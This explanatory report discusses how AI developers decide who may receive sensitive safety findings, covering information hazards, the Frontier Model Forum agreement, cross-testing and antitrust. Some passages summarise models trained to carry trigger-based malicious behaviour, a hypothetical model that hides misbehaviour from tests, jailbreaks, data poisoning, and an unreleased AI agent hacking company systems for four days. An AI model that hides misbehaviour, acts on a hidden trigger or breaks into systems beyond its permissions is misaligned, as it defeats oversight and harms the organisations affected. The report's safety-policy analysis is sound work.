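# Verifying Need-to-Know Before AI Organisations Share Sensitive Safety Findings

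## What does need-to-know mean, and why would AI developers have to verify it?

Need-to-know is the rule that people receive sensitive information only if they need it for a particular legitimate task, however senior or reliable they are. Armed forces and intelligence services made the rule familiar. For example, thousands of people helped to plan the Normandy landings of 1944, and most of them knew only the part they were working on.

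Companies that build advanced AI models now face a version of the same problem. They and the outside evaluators who test their models keep learning how those models fail. Sharing such a finding could help another company fix the same fault, but it could also help an attacker exploit it or show a competitor how the first company trains its models. The organisation that holds the finding (the sender) has to decide which people, teams, organisations or AI agents should receive it (the recipients).

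Inside one firm, a manager who knows both the finding and the staff can often decide in a short conversation who needs the details. Between rival firms, the sender knows what the finding contains and the recipient's employer knows what the recipient works on, but neither can easily learn what the other knows. A stranger can easily claim to need the details, so the sender wants some way to check.

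### Need and trust

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions of *need-to-know* in its glossary of security terms. The broader one is a decision by an authorised holder of official information that a prospective recipient requires specific information to carry out official duties. The holder therefore makes this decision for each piece of information, not once for each person, so an engineer who needs one finding may have no claim to a closely related one.

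Trustworthiness, unlike need-to-know, concerns whether a person or organisation will handle sensitive information honestly and within the rules. Organisations judge it by vetting, which means investigating the candidate's record and circumstances. Government rules for classified information require both trustworthiness and need-to-know. The US Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know* guidance explains to staff that a security clearance gives access only to material at or below its own level, and only when the job requires it. The guidance says this limits the damage from "a trusted insider who goes bad". Vetting sometimes misjudges people, and if every vetted person could read everything, a single misjudgement could expose all of it.

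### What counts as a sensitive safety finding

A sensitive safety finding is a result about a model's risks whose details could cause harm or reveal trade secrets if the wrong people obtained them. Four kinds are common.

One kind of sensitive finding is a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The exact wording the developer needs to block a jailbreak is also what an attacker needs to use it.

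Another is a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, gives as examples help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy. Even the method of measuring such a capability can be sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon has to contain a fair amount of information about building one.

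A training method that produces misbehaviour is a less obvious case, and the best-known example surprised its discoverers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model extra training on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so in 20% of cases on a set of selected questions, against 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. In one variant, the bad behaviour appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word, so a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss it. Betley and colleagues published their findings openly, and other groups soon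 extended them. A finding of this type is therefore not automatically too dangerous to publish, but a method that was more effective and harder to detect might be.

The last kind is a security incident, such as a theft or an intrusion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relayed a Bloomberg report of one in April 2026. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day it was announced. One of them worked as, or for, an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Other developers with similar suppliers would want to know exactly how the guess worked, but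 the same details would help anyone planning to try it on them.

Few safety findings are entirely sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations, and argues that information about the two carries different risks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also thought that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and transfer less well. If this holds for safety findings generally, an organisation can often share what is useful in a finding while withholding much of what is dangerous.

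### Information hazards

The underlying concept is the information hazard, which *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information, which also does harm, because he was interested in the puzzle of how knowledge itself can be harmful.

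Some of Bostrom's categories concern the form in which information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to drive a bomb, because a capable engineer who hears it may work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, because drawing attention to them can show an adversary with many options which one is worth pursuing. For a jailbreak, the data would be the prompt, the idea would be the general trick, and the attention hazard would come from a respected laboratory treating one old trick as urgent. Removing the details from a warning therefore makes it safer, but it can still reveal the idea or show which trick is worth pursuing.

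Other categories concern who gains from the information. Bostrom calls it an enemy hazard when information strengthens someone who means harm. A competitiveness hazard arises when information puts a rival in a better position, even if the rival has no ill will. The loss of intellectual property is a special case of this. A safety finding can carry both hazards, since a criminal may want the same document to cause harm that a rival firm wants in order to compete with A.

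Bostrom also describes embarrassment hazards, which complicate matters because a sender can pass off embarrassment as danger. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that developers may withhold evidence about their safety measures when it points to weak internal practice, and that pressure to publish might even discourage them from investigating thoroughly. Whoever holds the information decides who needs to know it, and can abuse that power. Good evidence of need therefore also helps the recipient somewhat, because it makes a refusal harder to justify on a pretext.

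Checking recipients only makes sense for the findings, probably a minority, that would do more harm than good if published openly. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of spreading knowledge outweigh the harm. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it.

### Five questions about a recipient

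When a finding falls into that minority, the sender has to answer five questions about anyone who asks for it. People often use the word "trusted" to cover all five.

1. Who is the recipient?
2. Is the recipient trustworthy?
3. Does the recipient need this particular information?
4. Can the recipient keep it safe?
5. What may the recipient do with it?

The last of these is about permitted use, meaning the only purposes for which the recipient has agreed to use the information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum accept such limits under their 2025 sharing agreement. Permitted use also covers onward sharing, where the recipient passes the information to anyone else.

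Suppose a university researcher asks for the details of a new jailbreak. Her passport is genuine, her record is spotless, and her project on defences cannot proceed without the prompt. She passes the checks on identity, trustworthiness and need, but she keeps her notes in a shared folder that forty students can open, so the sender should wait until she moves them. If the university's head of computer security asks for the same file, the sender should refuse because he has no use for it, even though he could store it securely.

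The Mythos incident is similar. Somebody had presumably established who the contractor was before granting access, but that did not show whether the contractor would stay within the access granted or keep the rest of a Discord group out.

### What a certificate is

A sender who cannot investigate every applicant has to rely on what others say about them. Here, a certificate is a statement about a recipient, signed by a named issuer, in a form that others can check. The issuer is responsible for its truth. The subject is whoever the statement describes, and the relying party is whoever acts on it, in this case the sender.

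These roles come from computer security, where certificates mostly establish which cryptographic key belongs to whom. One definition in NIST's *relying party* entry describes an entity that relies on someone's credentials, typically to grant access to information or a system. NIST's *Certificate Authority (CA)* entry defines such an authority as a trusted entity that issues and revokes certificates, so the issuer's duties continue after signing. Revoking a certificate means withdrawing it before its expiry date, for instance because the subject has changed jobs.

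A more general scheme comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) defines a credential as a set of claims, each with a subject, a property and a value. In its example, the subject is Pat, the property is "alumnus of" and the value is Example University. The university signs the claim, Pat holds it, and an employer checks it. The standard also allows claims about animals and things, so a credential could describe a team, a computer system or an AI agent.

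According to Sporny and colleagues, verification shows that the credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, but not that its claims are true. Before relying on those claims, the employer has to decide whether the issuer is a good authority on the matter and whether the claims are enough for the purpose.

The issuer of a certificate can state that someone works on model training at a given company, but it cannot normally state that she needs a particular finding, because the sender has not told the issuer what the finding is. To judge whether she needs it, the sender has to combine the certificate's facts about her with facts about the finding.

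### Developers A and B

In a hypothetical case, Developer A discovers that a common training step makes its models hide misbehaviour. The models pass A's ordinary tests but fail a new one that its researchers devised. In their write-up, the researchers warn about the training step, describe the new test, and give the exact data and settings that bring the effect out most strongly. Those details would help others find the cause, but they would also help someone produce such a model on purpose.

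Three people hear that A has found something and ask for the details. The first is a safety engineer at B, a competing developer, who runs the same training step on B's models. The second is a product strategist at B, who plans the company's releases and wants to know whether A's next model will be late. The third is an outside evaluator who tests models for several developers.

The engineer and the strategist can both prove that they work for B, and both may have passed the same background check and use the same secure network. A certificate that covered only those points would give both of them access. But they have different tasks, and so are likely to use the information differently. Even the strategist might have a fair claim to one sentence, saying that B should delay a release until its engineers have run a check, but not to the information behind it. The evaluator has a strong claim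 to the new test, because without it she would pass models that ought to fail. But it is less clear who can vouch for her, and because she has several clients, the information might spread to several places.

If A tells too few people, B keeps training models with the fault, and the harm to B's users may be serious. A also loses, because nobody outside checks its result, nobody at B finds a remedy that A's staff missed, and B has less reason to share its own findings next time. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that keeping safety research internal probably duplicates effort and risks leaving other laboratories to advance capabilities without it. There are signs that developers do share too little. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models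 could plausibly have the same vulnerability.

Secrecy can also slow down the people doing the secret work. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, staff ran calculations for the atomic bomb on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. Richard Feynman recalled that the work went very slowly until he got permission to tell them, and that they then began inventing better methods by themselves.

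If A tells too many people, the recipe may reach someone who wants a deceptive model, and B may learn things about A's training methods that A spent heavily to discover. The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, 20 recipients give a risk of about 2%, 1,000 give 63%, and 3,000 give 95%. Real leaks are not independent and nobody knows *p*, but the risk still rises as more people are told. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said of Mythos that 40 companies probably meant thousands of people, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

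Withholding a finding by mistake is easier to undo than sharing it by mistake. A can tell the engineer tomorrow what it withheld today, but revoking the strategist's certificate won't make the strategist forget. This favours caution only up to a point, because B may finish training a model while A is checking credentials. A three-month check may protect the recipe well but deliver the warning too late. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends enforceable handling rules, access tiers and use restrictions, but it also recommends putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness.

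## What do AI developers share with one another now, and with whom?

Rival AI developers have one standing channel for sensitive safety findings, a voluntary agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Some members also use the Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models directly. Several plans and pledges from late 2026 mostly concern standards and audits. These arrangements generally specify which companies take part and sometimes what they may do with the information. Outsiders know very little about how a company decides which of its employees need a particular finding.

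### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders wanted it to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members then signed the agreement. The Forum's director described it to a US House of Representatives subcommittee as a voluntary "side agreement" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), which suggests it is separate from the ordinary terms of membership.

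In a simpler effort that year, the Forum also helped to notify "researcher counterparts" at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. Selecting recipients by role is a rough test of their need to know. But these briefings drew on material that the members were publishing anyway, so briefing the wrong person would have done little harm.

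The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the information members share in this category can include what they know about likely attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm to society.

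Developer A's discovery that a common training step makes models hide misbehaviour would probably count as a vulnerability, although most of the Forum's examples involve an attacker and this fault can occur without one. The way outsiders guessed the location of Anthropic's Mythos model would count as a threat.

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in its May 2026 brief.

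| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build up intelligence on attackers |
| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific training, for example by generating synthetic data to close a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including automated benchmarks |
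| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

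Most of these are explicitly limited to safety and security purposes, but some purposes are much easier to police than others. If B's engineer says she used A's finding to look for the fault in B's own models, B can show the test she ran and the result. "Safety research" is harder to police because it is far broader, and much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful to customers.

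The list classifies purposes rather than people. No purpose on it would cover B's product strategist planning a launch around a delay at A. But if he wanted the same information to write a rule requiring B to test its models for the fault before release, he could plausibly cite safety guidance development. A would have to take B's word for which purpose he had, and he might sincerely have both.

Permitted use can also expose a finding to more people. If the engineer turns A's examples into synthetic training data to repair B's model, as the agreement allows, the information moves from a restricted document into a training pipeline, where more of B's staff can probably access it.

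### What members have shared so far

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that the companies had shared material in all three categories. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories". A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of working attacks, which are among the most sensitive information of this kind, so the companies seem willing to give competitors dangerous details as well as general warnings.

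The Forum also used the agreement to develop shared resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads. The resources include guidance on how models should respond to these prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing whether they do.

By May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither update gives the number of findings shared or of people who received them, or an example of a fault that one company fixed because another had warned it. The Forum is also reporting on its own scheme. It is reasonable to believe that members share real material through the channel, but hard to tell how much, or whether they hold back their most embarrassing findings.

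### Who receives a finding inside each company

The Forum has said little publicly about who receives the information. Its May brief says the agreement's narrow scope allows the Forum to bring together the teams "directly working to build technical solutions" and give them the information they need. This suggests that recipients are selected to some extent by job, which should include B's safety engineers but not its strategists.

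The rest is not public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page links to an announcement, a progress update and the May brief, but not to the agreement itself. Outsiders therefore cannot tell:

- who decides which members of a team take part, and whether the sender can object to one of them
- whether anyone vets them beyond their employer's ordinary checks
- whether contractors can take part
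- what happens to a person's access when she moves to a different team
- how far a recipient can pass a finding to colleagues

A list of the people who receive other companies' jailbreaks would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steal them, so there is a decent reason to keep the names secret. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who can receive them, since a published rule on contractors, for example, would give attackers little help.

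The Forum itself recommends that anyone designing a sharing scheme identify at the outset who needs access to what kinds of information. It warns that if the purpose is vague, participants receive a lot of material with no clear bearing on their decisions, while the people who most need a finding may miss it because nobody is responsible for receiving it. Meserole made a similar point to Congress, arguing that channels should favour meaningful and actionable information over volume. Need-to-know is usually a reason to tell fewer people, but here it also helps make sure that somebody at B reads A's warning.

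### Plans to include other companies

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced plans to pilot sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers. It also wanted to build more channels with governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. It was still working on the expansion in May.

At present, membership partly substitutes for a test of need. All six members develop advanced AI, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model is quite likely to be relevant to the others. They have also dealt with one another through the Forum for years. A new participant may build a different kind of model, or have a shorter record of handling other organisations' secrets. The more varied the participants become, the less a sender can infer from a company's membership.

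Meserole told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. That is probably right for the Forum's current members, but it does not help a small developer that has the same fault in its models and no relationship with anyone in the Forum.

### Sharing about copied models

Some members use the Forum for a more commercial problem, adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale against the provider's terms of service.

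In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts, particularly by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting its Claude model's abilities in this way.

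The companies want to detect copying and to identify and block those responsible. One sign is an unusually large volume of requests. A copier who splits its requests among several providers might look fairly ordinary to each, so comparing their records could reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. The people who need this information monitor accounts and traffic, and may have little contact with the researchers who study jailbreaks.

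There is a safety argument for the practice. Meserole explained to Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, so anyone can misuse the student model if the copier releases it openly. American laboratories also have a financial interest. According to one anonymous source in the Hindustan Times report, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit.

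Permitted use is harder to apply here because a list of suspected copiers helps a company protect both the public and its prices, and the same employee blocks the same account in either case. Uncertainty about antitrust law has limited the sharing, and Meserole asked for clearer official guidance on distillation in particular.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic also looked for faults in each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the weaknesses they found, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. After publication, anyone could read the findings, so the companies no longer needed to check who received them.

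In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies and their lawyers had worked earlier that year on a more formal arrangement, a legally binding contract under which each would search the other's models for vulnerabilities and hidden risks. Other outlets relayed the details, and AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* lists the main safeguards. Each company would get access only to models the other already sold, through the software interface (API) that customers use, and neither would retain the other's data.

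It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic completed the cross-testing deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing, but the original headline and SBS's account both described them as past. SBS reported that a person with knowledge of the talks did not know whether the companies had finished before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Both companies declined to comment.

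Cross-testing largely avoids the problem of proving need. If OpenAI finds a fault in Claude, the obvious recipient is Anthropic, because Anthropic can fix it. Deciding what the tester may keep is harder. To test a model thoroughly, OpenAI would have to collect a large number of its outputs, which could also be used to distil the model. A ban on retention addresses that risk directly, but a tester that has deleted its records cannot easily recheck a result that the other company disputes.

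Limiting access to released models protects trade secrets but excludes some of the models that most need testing. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days hacking the systems of OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The proposed contract would not have given Anthropic access to that agent. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, suggested in September that rival laboratories review each other's models before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead supported placing independent evaluators inside each company.

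### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning an organisation to set safety standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the idea with the other two (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies aimed to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) still described it as planned on 28 September.

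Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch a safety body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models before release. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run SAFA, and were also considering whether it should assess models itself.

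That last choice matters a good deal for information sharing. A body that only writes benchmarks needs general lessons about what goes wrong. If it tested unreleased models from three competitors, it would soon hold sensitive findings about all of them, and would have to decide whether the other two needed to know about a fault it found at one company.

The companies' model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry regulates itself. FINRA registers individual brokers as well as overseeing firms, so a close copy could in principle keep a register of people whom AI developers trust with findings, but the reported plans do not include one. SAFA also might not cover the whole industry, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, although Meta belongs to the Forum.

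### The White House Accord and the Paris call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord. As reported, it does not require companies to share safety findings with one another.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Information about faults therefore goes from engineers and auditors to the company's own board.

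The closest thing to a sharing clause in the accord is the companies' agreement to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They could discuss findings at these meetings, but a company could attend every one without sharing any.

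The signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. After they met officials on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and aim for their board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports no deadline for sharing anything between companies. The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. If that committee asks to see findings, companies will have to decide what its members need to know.

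A separate declaration from November 2026 comes a little closer to a duty to warn. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies committed to give early warnings and disclose the risks of their frontier models, partly so that signatories could respond to threats together. The article does not specify who should receive a warning or how detailed it should be. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed.

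### How well companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. This was one of eight voluntary commitments they made, and Apple joined them in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done to meet their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

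Four of the indicators concerned information sharing. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum or similar mechanism, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven (43.8%) got credit for a forum that shares information about risks, mostly because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Nine (56.3%) had published evidence of sharing with other companies, and two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, had published evidence of sharing non-public information with government. Across the four indicators, the companies scored 34 of 64 possible points, or 53%, the same as their average across all the commitments.

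The gap between 16 and seven is the most useful result here. Joining a body that could share findings is easy, and an outsider can learn little from membership alone about whether any findings are shared. However, a company that shared a great deal in private but published nothing about it would have scored zero. The evidence also stops three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement, so we cannot tell from the study whether that agreement changed anything.

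The same study also offers evidence on whether a recipient can keep a finding safe. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are often a developer's most valuable secret. Only Anthropic's publications indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Other companies may well have had such programmes without disclosing them, but a sender relying on public documents could not have known.

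Companies' own safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, give a sender little more information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes transparency, was 20%. A company that adopted all its peers' best practices would have scored 75% on governance, so the low scores are not simply the result of an impossible standard.

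Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, not what they did, and acknowledge that the two may differ. Seven of the 12 frameworks still scored zero on involving internal auditors, a gap that matters for permitted use. If B promises to use A's finding only for safety, someone at B who does not work on the product has to check that B keeps the promise, and most of the frameworks do not show who that would be.

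### Membership, contract or individual need

The arrangements differ mainly in whether they rely on a company's membership, a contract, or a judgement about the individual recipient.

| Arrangement | Status | Main check on a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Signed March 2025 | Company membership and contractual limits on use; some selection by team |
| Distillation sharing | Disclosed April 2026 | Company membership |
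| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Done in 2025 | None after publication |
| OpenAI–Anthropic contract | Completion unclear | Contract: released models only, no retention of data |
| SAFA | Planned in September 2026 | None announced |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | None reported, as it has no sharing clause |
| Paris call | Signed November 2026 | None reported |

Only the Forum is publicly known to address whether individual people need a finding, which it does by involving the right teams. This may be enough for Developer A when it shares a routine jailbreak, but if it were sharing instructions for making a deceptive model, it would want to know which members of Developer B's team were going to open the file.

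The number of readers inside each company can matter more than the number of companies. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking. If six companies each admit ten people, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. Adding a seventh company with ten readers raises it to about 7%, while letting 100 people at each of the original six read the finding raises it to 45%. The Forum's announced expansion may therefore add less risk than its unpublished internal rules, depending on how many readers those rules allow.

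The outside evaluator is in the weakest position of the three people who asked A for details. She has a strong claim to A's new test, but the Forum agreement gives her no access because she does not work for a member company. A would have to make its own contract with her and find its own way to check her claim.

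## Which laws decide who may receive a finding?

Several laws affect who may receive a finding. For Developer A in the United States, antitrust law is usually the main obstacle, because Developer B is a competitor. Export controls can also make a recipient's nationality matter, and trade-secret law gives A a reason to tell few people. Legislators did not write these laws with AI safety findings in mind, so a company's lawyers often decide whether its researchers may warn a rival.

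### What competitors may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, explains that courts apply it in two ways. Some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning courts will not consider justifications for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

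Courts normally judge information exchanges under the rule of reason. Rivals who know each other's plans can stop competing without agreeing to anything. If A tells B that its next model will be three months late, B can postpone its own launch and keep its prices up. Courts therefore treat future plans as more sensitive than old data, and one firm's details as more sensitive than an industry average. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement.

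Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, where US regulators already accept much sharing between rivals. Model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques resemble what security teams exchange. Sharing model capabilities, release timing and training investment is more likely to raise antitrust concerns. On that basis, a lawyer might sort A's write-up roughly as follows.

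| Part of A's write-up | Antitrust concern | Who at B needs it for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the training step | Low | The engineer |
| The new test | Low | The engineer |
| Data and settings that bring out the effect | Moderate, because they reveal how A trains its models | The engineer, if the test alone is not enough |
| Cost of the faulty training run | High | Nobody |
| Expected delay to A's next model | High | Nobody |

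A can delete the last two items without making the warning less useful. The data and settings are harder to decide on, because the engineer may need them to find the cause of the fault, but B could learn something commercially valuable from them.

### Clean teams

Companies planning a merger face a similar difficulty. They want to study each other's costs and customers to plan the combined business, but they remain competitors until the deal closes, if it closes at all. They often set up a *clean team*, a small group that may see the sensitive material and has no part in commercial decisions. Its members are typically outside consultants, lawyers, or employees who do not work on pricing, sales or product planning. A written agreement names the members, requires the documents to be stored separately, and lets members share only conclusions or aggregated figures outside the team, often after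 a lawyer has checked them. It may also bar members from commercial jobs for some months if the deal fails.

A clean team agreement applies need-to-know through a contract. It selects people by task and restricts them from passing the information on, even within their own company. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also recognise clean teams as a way to make information exchanges outside mergers safer.

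B's product strategist could not join a clean team, because anyone who plans launches is disqualified. B's safety engineer probably could, but the arrangement does not fit her role perfectly. A clean team in a merger mostly plans for a company that does not exist yet, whereas she has to change how B trains its models now. If B barred her from every decision about its products, she could not use the finding.

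B would instead have to control what its engineer passes on. She could tell her colleagues to drop the training step and run a new test, but she could not tell them how A trains its models or when A plans to launch. She could also tell the strategist that B's release must wait for a check, since B would then be deciding for itself on its own engineer's advice. If A and B agreed that both would wait, a court might see that as an agreement to restrict output.

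The outside evaluator is in some ways a more natural member, since merging companies often use outsiders for this work. But she has several clients, so her contracts would need to require her to keep each client's commercial information separate.

### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and possibly on limits to the computing power they use for training. Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

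Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver and had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He pointed to airlines, which also help one another on safety.

The heads of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law responded differently. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. Woodward said the government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to deal with AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los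 nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Woodward added that any leading laboratory that wanted a meeting could have one, but that none had asked.

By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but that memo explains how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes. Smalley (2026) notes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo creates no new legal obligations.

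Smaller developers objected that a waiver would protect the incumbents. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for AI. The objection is strong when leading companies want to decide together how fast everyone may develop models. It also has some force against sharing findings, since a group of large developers could fix a fault that its smaller rivals never hear about. The group could remedy this by admitting any developer that can show a need, which is easier if the test of need doesn't depend on membership.

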